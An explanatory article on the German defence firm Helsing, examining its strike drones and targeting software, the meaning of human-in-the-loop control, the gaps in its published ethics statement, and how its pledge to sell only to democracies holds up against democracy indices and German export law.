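# Helsing's ethics commitments and human control over its weapons

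## Helsing and the vocabulary of human control

Helsing is a German defence company based in Munich. It develops artificial intelligence for armed forces and builds machines that use it, mainly strike drones. A strike drone, also called a loitering munition, is an unmanned aircraft with a warhead that can wait or search over an area and destroys itself when it hits its target. Helsing presents itself as an arms maker with ethics at its core that serves only democracies and leaves the critical decisions to people. How much these commitments mean depends partly on a few military terms, several of which sound alike but have quite different meanings.

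### The company

Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in March 2021. Reil had been chief executive of NaturalMotion, a games company, according to the law firm POELLATH, which advised one of Helsing's investors. Scherf had been the partner in charge of aerospace and defence at the consultancy McKinsey and a special representative in the German defence ministry under Ursula von der Leyen. He told reporters in 2025 that the founders already believed Europe's democracies were under attack when they met in 2020, according to *Combat AI from Europe* by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. Köhler is a physicist and machine-learning engineer. His earlier company, Hellsicht, became part of Helsing, according to the Wikipedia article *Helsing (company)*. Reil and Scherf are now co-chief executives, and Köhler is president.

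Helsing's first large investor was Spotify co-founder Daniel Ek. His investment firm, Prima Materia, led a €100 million funding round in November 2021, and some musicians called for a boycott of Spotify in response. Ek now co-chairs the board with Tom Enders, a former chief executive of Airbus.

Helsing was most recently valued at $18 billion, in July 2026, when it raised $1.8 billion from investors including Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase and a Canadian pension fund. Lunden (2026), in *Helsing is now Europe's biggest defence tech startup*, understood that the American investment firm Dragoneer took the largest share. The list of investors was awkward for a company that sells European governments independence from foreign suppliers, and Dina (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*, emphasized how much of the money was American.

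Helsing's exact ownership stakes are not public. In mid-2024 Prima Materia held about 17%, the American venture firm General Catalyst about 12% and the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab about 5%, but two further funding rounds have changed those figures. In July 2025 Reil put the EU investors' share at 80%, at a press day described in Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025). The 2026 round sold a tenth of the company. Even if every buyer came from outside the EU, the EU share would still be about 72%, assuming earlier investors sold nothing. That fits the claim by Helsing (2026) that it remains "predominantly European-owned".

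Helsing grew from about 600 employees in July 2025 to more than 900 that September. An undated company profile, Formula Student Germany's *Helsing*, puts the number above 1,000. Germany has signed a framework agreement with Helsing and a competitor, Stark, for strike drones and other systems. The agreement is worth €4.3 billion if the government uses it in full. Helsing published no financial results with its 2026 funding round, and it is not known whether the company makes a profit.

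Helsing started with software for other manufacturers' weapons and later added hardware of its own. Its main products, going by Helsing's *Fact sheet* (2025) and more recent announcements, are:

- Altra, software that combines reconnaissance data and passes targets to artillery and strike drones;
- HF-1, a strike drone with a plywood body, which Ukrainian manufacturers build and Helsing equips with software;
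- HX-2, a 12-kilogram strike drone that Helsing designs and builds itself;
- Centaur, an AI pilot for combat aircraft;
- CA-1 Europa, an unmanned combat jet of about four tonnes, still in development;
- Cirra, software that analyses radar and radio signals for electronic warfare;
- SG-1 Fathom, an underwater glider for surveillance;
- Lura, software that identifies ships and submarines by their sound;
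- Contra, an air-defence system with two types of interceptor missile;
- Clarity, software that finds and assigns targets.

The CA-1 comes in two versions, one for attacks with weapons and one for electronic warfare, which Helsing (2026) announced in June. Contra and Clarity are the newest products on the list. Helsing presented Contra in October 2026 as a defence against fast attack drones, at under $100,000 per shot (Sprenger, 2026, *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia’s fast-flying Geran drones*). Clarity, which followed in November, searches large amounts of data for military forces, installations and positions, and prepares the results so that a commander can attack each target with a suitable weapon, according to *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026).

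### The kill chain

Armed forces break an attack into a sequence of steps called the kill chain. The steps are find, fix, track, select, attack and assess. Suppose an enemy tank stands at the edge of a wood, 40 kilometres behind the front.

A reconnaissance drone passes overhead and its camera records a shape among the trees. Automatic target recognition software, which detects and classifies objects in sensor images, runs on the drone or on the ground and labels the shape a tank (find). The software or an operator then works out the coordinates (fix). When the tank drives off, the drone keeps its camera on it (track). The next step is the decision to attack this tank and the choice of weapon (select). A strike drone flies out and dives onto the tank (attack). The reconnaissance drone then films the result, and if the tank is still moving, the unit may send another strike drone (assess).

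Most of the argument about AI in weapons concerns one step in this sequence, the engagement decision. This is the decision to attack a particular target, as distinct from finding, classifying or tracking it. Correctly classifying a target as a tank does not settle whether to attack it, because the tank may belong to the drone operator's own side or already be wrecked, its crew may be surrendering, or civilians may be sheltering nearby.

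Software can still influence an engagement decision that formally belongs to a person, because the earlier steps determine what that person sees. An operator who receives a still picture, with a box around the vehicle and the word "tank" beside it, knows mainly what the software has concluded, and much less than one who has watched the tank for an hour. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

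Helsing sells products for almost every step from recognising a target to striking it. Clarity covers the early steps. The trade outlet hartpunkt describes it in *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026) as a platform for recognising and assigning targets. Altra connects reconnaissance with the attack. Janes reported that its ground stations let a user upload a mission to a drone, take control of the drone and designate a target. The HX-2 drone carries out the strike. Finding where a person decides requires looking at all these steps together, because the drone may be carrying out a choice that a person or software made several steps earlier.

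Terminal guidance is software that keeps a drone on a chosen target during the last part of its flight, even if the radio link fails. It matters a great deal in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the connection between drone and operator. If an operator approves a strike on a tank and then loses the connection, terminal guidance can still steer the drone into the tank. Ukrinform reported that Helsing's drones already work this way. The operator has made the engagement decision and the software only steers, but without a connection the operator cannot call off the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the tank.

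### In, on and out of the loop

Three common expressions describe where the person stands in relation to the engagement decision.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. The strike drone reaches the wood and sends back a picture, and it attacks only if the operator confirms that this is the tank and that the drone may hit it.

With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without further approval while a person watches and can stop it. The drone's software picks out the tank and begins the attack, and the operator has perhaps ten seconds to abort. If she does nothing because she is tired or looking at another screen, the drone hits the tank.

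"Out of the loop" means that nobody approves the particular attack or can stop it. For example, a unit launches a drone with instructions to search a square of countryside and attack any tank it finds there. The operator learns the outcome later, if at all.

These arrangements differ sharply when a drone loses its radio link. With a human in the loop, a drone that loses contact before approval must not strike. With a human on the loop, the same failure removes the only safeguard, because the order to stop cannot get through. Unless the manufacturer has programmed the drone to break off when it loses contact, the human is then out of the loop. Lost links are common on battlefields with heavy jamming, and a drone's response to one is often better evidence of human control than the manufacturer's brochure.

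The same drone can operate in all three ways. Simon Brünjes, who heads Helsing's land business, told reporters in 2025 that it was technically possible to remove the person from the kill chain but that the company had decided against it, according to Resilience Media. Because the difference lies in software and operating rules, which a manufacturer or an army can change, an outsider cannot tell from the airframe which way a drone operates.

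In diplomacy, a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without human involvement, though states dispute the exact definition. A drone that searches an area of countryside for tanks and attacks them by itself is a LAWS under almost any version. A drone that uses terminal guidance to hit a tank chosen by an operator is not a LAWS under this definition, because a person selected the target. A drone that has all the software for an independent attack, but whose users always require approval, is harder to classify. It is a LAWS if the definition is based on what the drone is able to do, but not if it is based on how soldiers use it.

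States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The older phrase in that debate, "meaningful human control", refers to the degree of human control that any use of force should retain. Germany, among others, now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which means that the human involvement required depends on the situation.

### Why the words matter

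Two units could attack the tank in the wood with the same model of drone, the HX-2. Ukrinform gives its cruising speed as 80 to 90 kilometres per hour, so the 40-kilometre flight takes about half an hour. In one unit, the operator looks at the drone's picture when it arrives and approves the target. In the other, the operator specifies the area and the type of target, launches the drone and turns to the next task.

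Both units can truthfully call their weapon "human controlled", because even the operator who only launches it has chosen the place, the time and the kind of object to attack. But half an hour later, the tank may have left, and a tractor or a recovery vehicle with a medical team may be in its place. An operator who checks the target when the weapon arrives has a chance to notice, but if the operator only launches the weapon, avoiding a mistaken strike depends on whether the software can distinguish the new vehicle from a tank.

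Launching a weapon and approving a target are different acts, and a single label for both hides a difference that most people would want to know about. A defender of the launch-only method could compare it to artillery, because a gunner fires at coordinates, cannot call the shell back and often never sees the target, and nobody regards a howitzer as an autonomous weapon. The comparison has some force, and a drone that looks before it strikes may well hit fewer wrong targets than a shell. But a shell lands more or less where the gunner aimed it, and the gunner answers for that choice of place. The operator of a searching drone relies on software to choose later among the objects it finds, in conditions that nobody has yet seen.

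Requiring a person to approve every target does not guarantee human control either. Altra lets one operator direct dozens of drones as a swarm, and an operator who has to approve twenty targets in two minutes has six seconds for each. That still meets the definition of a human in the loop, but it may not be much of a check.

Everyday descriptions of Helsing's products seldom cover this. Dina writes that the company's systems leave humans "in charge of the decisions that matter", which could describe either unit in the example, depending on which decisions one thinks matter. Hartpunkt's *CONTRA, AD-1 Inferno und AD-2 Ambush* (2026) calls the air-defence system "autonomous", which could mean that it fires without approval or only that it tracks incoming drones and plans the interception by itself.

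### The three commitments

Helsing has committed itself to an ethics process. On its website, the company describes standardised internal procedures for ethical questions and regular workshops for staff.

It has also committed itself to selling only to democracies. The company says that it has guidelines, partly quantitative, for judging which countries qualify.

The remaining commitment is that people stay involved in critical decisions. Brünjes stated this most concretely at the 2025 press day, where he said that Helsing's drones require a human to sign off on an attack. In the terms used here, that means a human in the loop at the engagement decision, which is much more specific than a promise of human control.

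## What the published ethics statement says and leaves out

Helsing publishes its ethics statement on the company page of its website, in about 350 words under five short headings. Some of the sentences are promises, and others describe procedures the company says it already follows. The rest are opinions about democracy, defence and technology, which do not commit Helsing to anything.

### The text, claim by claim

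The text opens with Helsing's view that protecting open, democratic societies is a civic duty and that this increasingly requires technologies such as AI. Helsing concludes that democracies have a special responsibility to be "thoughtful" about developing and deploying such technologies. Being thoughtful is compatible with almost any decision, including a decision to build a weapon. In May 2025 Helsing used stronger words on its home page, "the highest ethical standards", but did not set out those standards there.

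Helsing also does not define "ethics". *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), an interview study of AI firms and US defence contracts, found that every interviewee used the word but that they did not agree on its meaning. For some it depended on how harmful a product's effects would be, and a few connected it with their firm's commercial interests. Most said that their own firms would accept any use the US defence department required. The study covered firms selling to the American military, so it is only indirect evidence about Helsing, but it is a reason to look for specific commitments behind the general term.

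In its ethics statement, Helsing says it has "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" that help it think about potential customer countries, and that it looks for more context when a case is difficult. The wording is softer than the company's reputation suggests. Helsing writes about choosing "the democracies we work with", which implies that it sells only to democracies, but the statement never says that it refuses to sell to anyone else.

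The firmest promise in the statement is that Helsing's internal ethics processes "must be transparent and standardised", so that they provide accountability "both at the time and historically". Standardised processes should take similar cases through the same steps, and accountability years later also requires records of how each decision was made. But Helsing does not specify to whom the processes must be transparent. The most natural reading is that employees can see how the company reached a decision, but journalists and members of the Bundestag gain no right to do so.

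The most informative passage in Helsing's ethics statement is about the human in the loop. The company warns that a person's ability to scrutinise AI depends strongly on mental workload, fatigue, interface design and how reliable the AI seems. This is candid for a company that sells such systems, and it anticipates the problem of automation bias. Helsing adds that it is "required to address these issues" every day, but does not say who requires it or what counts as a solution. It calls the topic of a human in the loop "well established" and goes on to discuss the difficulties, but never promises in the ethics text that a person will approve each attack.

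The statement also says "we need to make the underlying technology understandable, transparent and auditable." This reads like a promise about Helsing's products, but it is unclear who "we" are. In the sentence before, Helsing uses the word for open societies in general, and if it means the same here, no one in particular is responsible. Even if Helsing means itself, it does not specify what "auditable" involves. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2025) argue that defence organisations tend to skip a step between stating principles and writing guidance. In that step, they must choose whom to involve, what kind of accountability they want, what an audit must cover and how to keep decisions traceable, and each choice has trade-offs. Helsing has not published its choices. It could call a drone's software auditable even if only the ministry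 that buys it could inspect it.

The statement ends with a section on staff. Helsing says that ethics comes up in nearly every job interview and that employees attend regular workshops where they practise assessing particular cases and weighing the trade-offs. Both claims are plausible, and both describe procedure. Antoine Bordes, who moved from Meta to become Helsing's chief scientist, told École Polytechnique that he had asked himself the same questions as the engineers he now interviews, including what the technologies he develops would be used for. Co-chief executive Gundbert Scherf told the magazine Der Spiegel that many employees come from outside the defence industry and want to be able to stand morally behind their products, according to osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Demands Europe‑Only NATO Armaments for the Eastern Front*. Neither man is neutral, but a company that recruits from big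 technology firms needs an answer to such questions.

The workshops appear to be advisory. Contrary Research, an investment research publisher, reports that they let everyone contribute to decisions about which countries Helsing sells to, but the founders decide. Staff may still have influence. According to Resilience Media, Helsing's chief operating officer, Sam Rogerson, told reporters in 2025 that the AI specialists the company wants are expensive and hope to be more than "coders for hire". If enough of them left because they objected to a project, it would hurt the company. But the ethics statement contains nothing about how often the workshops take place or whether one has ever changed a decision, and it gives employees no right to refuse work on a particular weapon.

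### Four questions for each promise

The table shows whom each promise in the ethics text binds, what it forbids, who checks that the company keeps it, and what follows if the company breaks it. These details help to show whether a promise can limit a company. The table includes everything in the text that could fairly be called a promise, including the implied one about customers and the stated aim of thinking about ethical questions "ahead of time".

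| Promise | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers are democracies (implied) | Helsing | Sales to other states, by implication | The founders decide; no outside body named | No consequence named |
| Ethics processes are transparent and standardised | Helsing | Handling similar cases differently, by implication | Nobody named | No consequence named |
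| Technology is understandable, transparent and auditable | Helsing or "open societies" | Nothing specific | Nobody named | No consequence named |
| Helsing thinks about ethical questions ahead of time | Helsing | Nothing | Nobody named | No consequence named |

The gaps in the ethics text matter most in hard cases. Suppose a well-established democracy asks Helsing for a version of its strike drone that searches an area and attacks tanks without anyone's approval. Helsing might well refuse, but the ethics text gives it no grounds to. The guidelines on countries don't rule out the sale, because the customer is a democracy. The passage on the human in the loop warns about tired operators, which someone could even use as an argument for removing the operator. And Helsing writes that sovereign democracies should have control over "the ethical decisions and trade-offs involved", which suggests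 that the choice belongs to the government placing the order.

Helsing names no type of weapon that it will not build. It also does not publish the criteria in its guidelines, identify an outside reviewer or report on business that it has turned down. It may still have detailed internal rules on all of these points, and it has some good reasons for discretion. A public score for each country would offend governments that Helsing hopes to serve, and a list of rejected projects could reveal what an army is planning. These reasons justify keeping names and technical details secret, but they are much weaker reasons for not stating whether an outside reviewer exists or how many requests the company refused in a year.

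### What a checkable rule looks like

By contrast, the UK Ministry of Defence's internal directive on AI, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), includes an annual reporting requirement among its many general principles. Every year, the executive boards of the ministry's main organisations must give the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, a "Statement of AI Ethical Assurance" supported by auditable evidence.

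The rule requires specific boards to deliver a statement and the evidence by the end of the year, so a breach is easy to recognise. A named official outside the board receives the statement. The rule does not specify the consequences of a breach. Elsewhere in the directive, the ministry requires its staff to halt the development or deployment of an AI system that presents unacceptable ethical risks, for example if it is already causing severe harm.

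The requirement has several weaknesses. The ministry is checking itself, and the rule does not oblige it to publish the statements. Staff who cannot comply with part of the directive may adapt it if they assess and manage the additional risk. The rule also does not address whether a particular weapon is acceptable, so a board could submit complete paperwork for a system that many people would find abhorrent. The directive applies to the ministry's own staff, while suppliers such as Helsing "should" share in the effort but are not required to.

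Still, a member of parliament could ask the minister whether all the statements arrived last year, and the answer would be yes or no. Helsing's promise of transparent and standardised processes can't be checked that way. The company could fix this fairly easily, for instance by committing to give its board an annual list of every country and project it has rejected, with reasons, and to have an outside reviewer publish the totals, which would not need to name any customer.

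### What Helsing has said elsewhere

Helsing's managers have gone further when talking to journalists than the company has on its website. The clearest statement still comes from Simon Brünjes, who said that a person must sign off each attack. He gave a moral reason for this at the 2025 press day. Near the front in Ukraine, he had seen targets close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and he wanted a human to make the decision in such places.

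In the same discussion, however, Brünjes made an exception. A full-scale war with Russia or China would be "a different question", Resilience Media reported, because a country could lose if it failed to match an opponent with no such scruples. At the same event, the Helsing team said Germany must prepare for a full-scale war with Russia in which the German army would use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day. The promise of human approval is therefore least certain in the war that Helsing's drones are supposed to deter. Brünjes was speaking in what the outlet called a heated discussion and may have been thinking aloud rather than announcing company policy, but nobody outside Helsing can tell without a written rule.

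According to osna.fm, Scherf told Der Spiegel that Helsing does not build autonomous killer machines and that no machine in its system makes any decision, and he made no exception. He thus presented the limit as a fact about the products, while the other senior manager described it as a choice that Helsing might abandon in a major war. The ethics text contains no such limit.

Other military AI companies have explained themselves to parliaments. In April 2023, the American data company Palantir described its engineering principles and answered a committee's questions in its *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023). Helsing is not known to have made a similar submission, though one may exist. It was also absent from the session recorded in the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), where managers from Palantir, the American drone maker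 Anduril and the British firm Faculty testified. That absence proves little, since it was only one session and a Munich firm is not an obvious witness for a British committee. Giving evidence puts a company's principles on a public record, where members of parliament can question them and later hold the company to them, though it does not make the company more ethical.

Helsing says in its ethics text that its work puts it in a unique position to contribute to public debate and international guidelines. IMI (2025), a German research group critical of the arms industry, describes Helsing as one of the start-ups helping to shape new European military strategies. Scherf has argued publicly that Europe must be able to find its own targets and that the EU should reform its procurement rules. These contributions to public debate concern what Europe should buy and from whom, and do not supply the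 criteria, weapon limits or outside review missing from the ethics text.

### New hardware, same ethics text

Helsing's company page had the same ethics text, word for word, in September 2025 and March 2026, but the description of its business changed. In September 2025, Helsing said it worked with governments and industry partners to improve "existing hardware assets". By March 2026, it had added that it also deploys "our own software-defined hardware".

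Helsing was already making weapons before the new line appeared. The company had unveiled the HX-2 in December 2024, and its home page listed the drone among its products in May 2025. The new line corrected an outdated description.

Leaving the ethics statement unchanged is harder to defend when Helsing makes the weapon itself. When it supplies software for another manufacturer's aircraft, that manufacturer and the customer decide much of what the finished weapon can do. With its own drone, Helsing has to decide what the aircraft does when it loses its radio link and whether its software will allow an attack without human approval. Helsing has published no specific rules for its weapons, and its general principles need such rules even if they don't need rewriting for each new product.

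### The argument for building the weapons

Helsing also uses the ethics text to justify its existence. It writes that if open societies care about ethics, they "cannot leave the development of advanced defence technologies to third parties". Its reasoning is roughly that democracies need advanced weapons to deter attackers, and that the people who develop a weapon make ethical choices, such as how certain the software must be before it labels something a tank. A society that wants its own values to guide those choices must therefore develop the weapons itself.

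Helsing does not identify the "third parties". They could be authoritarian states, or foreign suppliers from which European governments would otherwise have to buy. Co-chief executive Torsten Reil has also applied the idea to individual engineers. He could not understand why Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018, and asked who would do such work if Google's best engineers would not. Contrary Research quotes the remark in its account of how Helsing began.

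A version of this idea also appears outside Helsing. The retired German general Ansgar Rieks and a Professor Koch discussed Europe's planned air combat system in an Ethics and Armed Forces interview, *If you do without superior technologies*. According to the rest of the title, anyone who does so also gives up the chance to behave ethically.

Much of the statement's argument is persuasive. A government that buys a sealed system from abroad may be unable to inspect the software, let alone change how cautiously it is configured. Engineers who refuse on ethical grounds to work on a weapon do not prevent it from being made if others are willing to build it.

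The argument is weakest in its last step. It gives open societies a reason to control the development of weapons, but it does not establish which weapons they should develop or where they should stop. Someone who wanted drones that choose their own targets could accept every premise. Control over a trade-off is valuable only if a society makes the trade-off well, which requires limits on weapons as well as the capacity to produce them.

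Competition makes the problem worse. If democracies must build advanced weapons because their opponents do, the same reasoning can lead them to drop any restriction their opponents ignore. Brünjes's exception for a full-scale war follows this logic. The least scrupulous side would then set the standard for everyone, which Helsing's argument was supposed to prevent.

Elke Schwarz, a professor of political theory at Queen Mary University of London, argues that work on responsible military AI largely focuses on making systems comply with the law and neglects wider ethics and moral responsibility. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) warns that a label as loose as "responsible AI" can strip ethical thinking of its substance, and she would rather ask whether present choices are leading to a more violent future. Helsing's text assumes that more advanced weapons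 will deter attackers, but careful design would not undo the harm if those weapons instead made governments quicker to use force.

Schwarz also sees a problem in how these companies raise money. She argues in *Beware the Hype* that venture capital investors need start-ups to grow fast, which conflicts with the nature of technology used for life-and-death decisions. Reil's view of the market suggests how strong the pressure is. He expects that 80% of Europe's defence start-ups "probably won't make it" (Bloomberg, *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe*, 2025). In such a market, turning down an order on ethical grounds is expensive, and a company with no published rule can accept the order without anyone noticing a change of policy.

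The Recursive's *Europe's defense tech debate needs context, not moral panic* gives the industry's answer to Schwarz. It cites the war in Europe and decades of underinvestment, insists that speed is not the same as recklessness, and calls accountability and robust guardrails "non-negotiable". A defender of Helsing could add that a country that loses a war to Russia will have no ethical standards left to control, so a limit that makes defeat more likely is poor ethics. This is a serious argument for allowing exceptions in an emergency, but a company can specify in advance who may lift a limit, under what circumstances and for how long. Helsing has not published such a limit or any exceptions to it.

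## The pledge to sell only to democracies

Helsing has presented itself as serving or protecting democracies since its founding. An early slogan was "AI to serve democracies", while Contrary Research gives the founding tagline as "Artificial intelligence to protect democracies". By 2025 the motto on the company's home page was "Protecting our democracies". Below it, Helsing wrote that it provides its products "to democracies so that they can deter and protect".

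These phrases commit the company to different things. Serving democracies means having them as customers, but a company could also protect them by arming a friendly dictatorship on their border. The line about providing products to democracies comes closest to a sales rule, though it describes what Helsing does without excluding other buyers. Contrary Research goes further and writes that Helsing intends to sell only to democracies, mainly European members of NATO.

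The company has since looked beyond Europe to Japan. The army there is field-testing its HX-2 strike drone, and the internet group Rakuten is helping it enter a market that has only just opened to foreign weapons, as Stanciuc reported in *Europe’s defence-AI champion Helsing is using Rakuten to break into Japan’s arms* (2026). Japan is an easy case for the pledge, since it scores well on every major index of democracy.

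### How Helsing screens countries

Helsing started with the Democracy Index, a ranking by the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of the group that publishes The Economist. According to Contrary Research, the index did not settle questions such as whether a borderline country counts as a democracy and what moral standards it follows in war.

Torsten Reil discussed the company on a podcast in December 2024, 20VC's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024). An automated summary of the episode, Recall's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024), suggests that Helsing still used the index as a starting point. Countries near the top or bottom were easy to decide on. For those in the middle, the company also considered changes of government, membership of democratic alliances and the likely effect on other democracies. The summary may contain mistakes, but it fits Helsing's published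 reference to "quantitative and qualitative guidelines".

Helsing has not published the score at which a country becomes a middle case, how much the other factors count or which countries it has approved. By contrast, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey told Canadian parliamentarians that the firm does no work for the defence agencies of countries that score below six on the EIU index, according to openparliament.ca. Scherf, a former McKinsey partner, may well know the rule, but there is no evidence that Helsing adopted it.

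In 2023 the magazine WIRED asked the founders whether they would sell to Poland or Hungary and got no answer. Both countries were then in long disputes with the EU over the independence of their courts, but both scored above six. If Helsing had published a cut-off like McKinsey's, outsiders would have known that the answer was yes, though some of Helsing's staff might have disliked it. Helsing appears not to have answered publicly since. Reil's remarks about middle-ranking countries come closest to an answer. He listed a change of government as one factor, which could have counted in Poland's favour after its voters replaced the government in October 2023, but the summary doesn't mention either country.

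### Seven countries under three indices

Without Helsing's own cut-off, the best available test is to try plausible ones. The EIU scores countries from 0 to 10 on elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. It calls a country with more than 8 points a full democracy, one with more than 6 a flawed democracy, one with more than 4 a hybrid regime, and one with 4 or less an authoritarian regime.

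Freedom House, an American non-profit, awards each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, then labels it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, combines several experts' ratings of each country. It counts a country as a democracy if its elections are free and fair in practice and its citizens have basic freedoms of speech and association. V-Dem calls a country an electoral autocracy if it holds multiparty elections that fall short of this standard.

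The table applies four possible rules to each country's scores for 2024.

| Country | EIU score | EIU: 6 or more | EIU: above 8 | Freedom House: Free | V-Dem: democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.73 | Pass | Pass | Pass (95) | Pass |
| United Kingdom | 8.34 | Pass | Pass | Pass (92) | Pass |
| Estonia | 8.13 | Pass | Pass | Pass (96) | Pass |
| France | 7.99 | Pass | Fail | Pass (89) | Pass |
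| Hungary | 6.51 | Pass | Fail | Fail (65) | Fail |
| Ukraine | 4.90 | Fail | Fail | Fail (51) | Fail |
| Turkey | 4.26 | Fail | Fail | Fail (33) | Fail |

All three publishers revise their ratings every year, so a borderline country's classification may have changed since. Hungary's ratings here do not account for its parliamentary election in April 2026.

Germany, the UK and Estonia pass every test, and Turkey passes none. France's EIU score slipped from 8.07 to 7.99, a hundredth of a point short of the top category. This shows how arbitrary a strict cut-off can be, since few people would think the drop made France an unsuitable customer.

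The choice of index matters most for Hungary. A company using McKinsey's rule could sell to Hungary, while one using either of the other indices could not. A firm that keeps both its index and its cut-off private could therefore approve or reject Hungary and attribute either decision to a quantitative guideline.

Ukraine fails all four tests. Lowering the EIU cut-off to admit Ukraine would also admit Morocco, which scored slightly higher and where the king holds much of the power. Accepting countries that Freedom House rates "Partly Free" would admit Ukraine and exclude Turkey, but it would also admit Hungary, and the rating is an odd standard for a company that says it sells to democracies. Helsing must have approved Ukraine on other grounds.

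### Ukraine as a customer

Ukraine is the main combat user of Helsing's drones, and the company has agreed to supply thousands of them. It is also rated lower than Germany and Estonia, the other two customers that Contrary Research lists.

Ukraine's low ratings partly reflect wartime restrictions. The country has been under martial law since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian law forbids national elections during martial law, so it held neither the parliamentary election due in 2023 nor the presidential election due in 2024. The government also restricts broadcasting and stops most men of fighting age from leaving the country. These measures lower a country's score whatever the reason for them, but postponing a vote while missiles hit the country's cities is different from cancelling one to stay in power. Ukrainians can also still restrain their leaders to some extent.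 In July 2025 parliament curbed the independence of two anti-corruption agencies, then reversed the decision within ten days after street protests.

But the war does not explain the whole gap. The EIU gave Ukraine 5.57 in 2021, before the full-scale invasion, so it would already have failed a cut-off of six. Corruption and weak courts were long-standing problems.

The other factors Reil listed make a better case for Helsing's decision. Ukraine has been an EU candidate since 2022, and a Russian victory would endanger the democracies next to it. Most European governments have sent weapons for the same reasons. It would be strange for a company founded to protect European democracies to refuse the country that is fighting their most likely attacker.

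But if a country can qualify because of whom it is fighting, the pledge no longer depends only on how that country governs itself. A Gulf monarchy that shoots down Iranian drones or an authoritarian state on China's border could make a similar argument. Helsing can reasonably reply that Ukraine has competitive politics and wants to join the EU, while such a monarchy has no real opposition and no intention of holding free elections. Helsing has not published a rule that makes this distinction. Such a rule could, for instance, admit a country below the cut-off only if it had a functioning electoral system before an invasion and has committed to resuming elections afterwards.

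Helsing's work in Ukraine is also weak evidence of whether the pledge restrains the company, because Helsing had strong commercial reasons to work there. Ukrinform describes Ukraine's defensive war as crucial in shaping the start-up. Refusing a large order from a country would be better evidence, but Helsing has never named a country it turned down in this way.

### What German law requires anyway

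Even without the pledge, Helsing could not sell its weapons freely. Germany's constitution forbids anyone to make, transport or trade weapons of war without the federal government's permission. Under the War Weapons Control Act, companies have no right to a licence, and the government must refuse one if there is a danger that the buyer will use the weapons in a war of aggression, or if the delivery would breach Germany's international obligations. Foreign trade law covers other military goods, including software and technical knowledge. A complete strike drone with a warhead most likely falls under the stricter act, while targeting software on its own probably falls under foreign trade law. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison.

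The controls also apply to transfers within a company. A German defence start-up needs a licence to transfer controlled goods to its own offices abroad, according to Orrick's *Legal Ninja Snapshot Understanding Export Control Regulations for Defense Startups in Germany* (2025). It also needs one when someone abroad opens controlled software or when it stores controlled data on a foreign server. Helsing has businesses in Britain and France, so it may need a German licence before an engineer in London can open code written in Munich.

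In early 2026, members of the opposition party AfD asked the government how it prevents German drone software from ending up in fully autonomous warfare abroad, for example through a later software update. The government replied in answer 7 of the Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026, printed paper 21/5169) that it decides on each licence individually, after a careful review that includes foreign and security policy, legal obligations and the intended use in the recipient country. It named no statute and did not address updates, which matter for a product like the HX-2 because they could change what the drone does without the supplier shipping new hardware. An update sent abroad may well need a separate licence, but the government did not confirm this.

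These rules do not require the customer to be a democracy. In the first half of 2026, the government licensed arms exports worth €13.87 billion, according to preliminary figures in the news agency dpa-AFX's *Bund genehmigt Rüstungsexporte in Rekordumfang* (2026). About €9 billion of that, or roughly 65%, was for EU and NATO members and close partners, compared with 83% a year earlier. The government later raised the total to €15.5 billion in its full report, according to the Bundestag's *Rüstungsexporte im ersten Halbjahr 2026* (2026).

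In the preliminary figures, licences for "third countries", those outside the favoured group, came to €4.9 billion. Ukraine, the largest recipient overall, accounted for about half of that, so the falling share does not by itself mean that Germany is arming more dictatorships. German law, like the democracy indices, puts Ukraine in the category that calls for more scrutiny, and the government approves the exports for political reasons.

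The government also approves sales to countries that no index counts as democratic. German arms sales to six Gulf states exceeded €448 million, with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as the biggest buyers, according to Yeni Özgür Politika's *Körfez’i hızla silahlandırıyor*.

### When a customer stops being a democracy

A country can pass Helsing's screen, receive several thousand drones and then elect a government that dismantles its courts. An index may be slow to reflect such a decline. Hungary's EIU score fell from 7.53 in 2006 to 6.51 in 2024 but never dropped below six, although V-Dem had reclassified the country as an electoral autocracy by 2020. A company that relied on the EIU alone would never have had a reason to stop selling to Hungary.

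Helsing has not explained how often it reviews existing customers or what it does when one no longer qualifies. It would have some influence over such a customer because it could withhold updates, new drones and technical support. AI software goes out of date quickly as armies change their camouflage and jamming, so a drone without updates becomes less useful.

Withholding updates would take effect slowly, and existing drones would keep flying in the meantime. It would also hurt sales, because Helsing promises governments sovereign control over their weapons, and a government would hesitate to buy a drone if the company might cut off support over an election result the company disliked. A remote switch to disable delivered drones would be more effective, but drones fitted with one would be even harder to sell. The German government can revoke a licence for weapons of war at any time, which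 would stop later deliveries but not recover drones already delivered.

The most practical time to plan for a customer becoming less democratic is before the first delivery. The contract could name a democracy index, a minimum score and how many years below that score would end software support. It is not clear whether any of Helsing's contracts do this.

### Software in other companies' aircraft

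Helsing also supplies software for aircraft that other companies build and export, so it may never have screened the final customer. The two main cases are the Eurofighter and the Swedish Gripen E.

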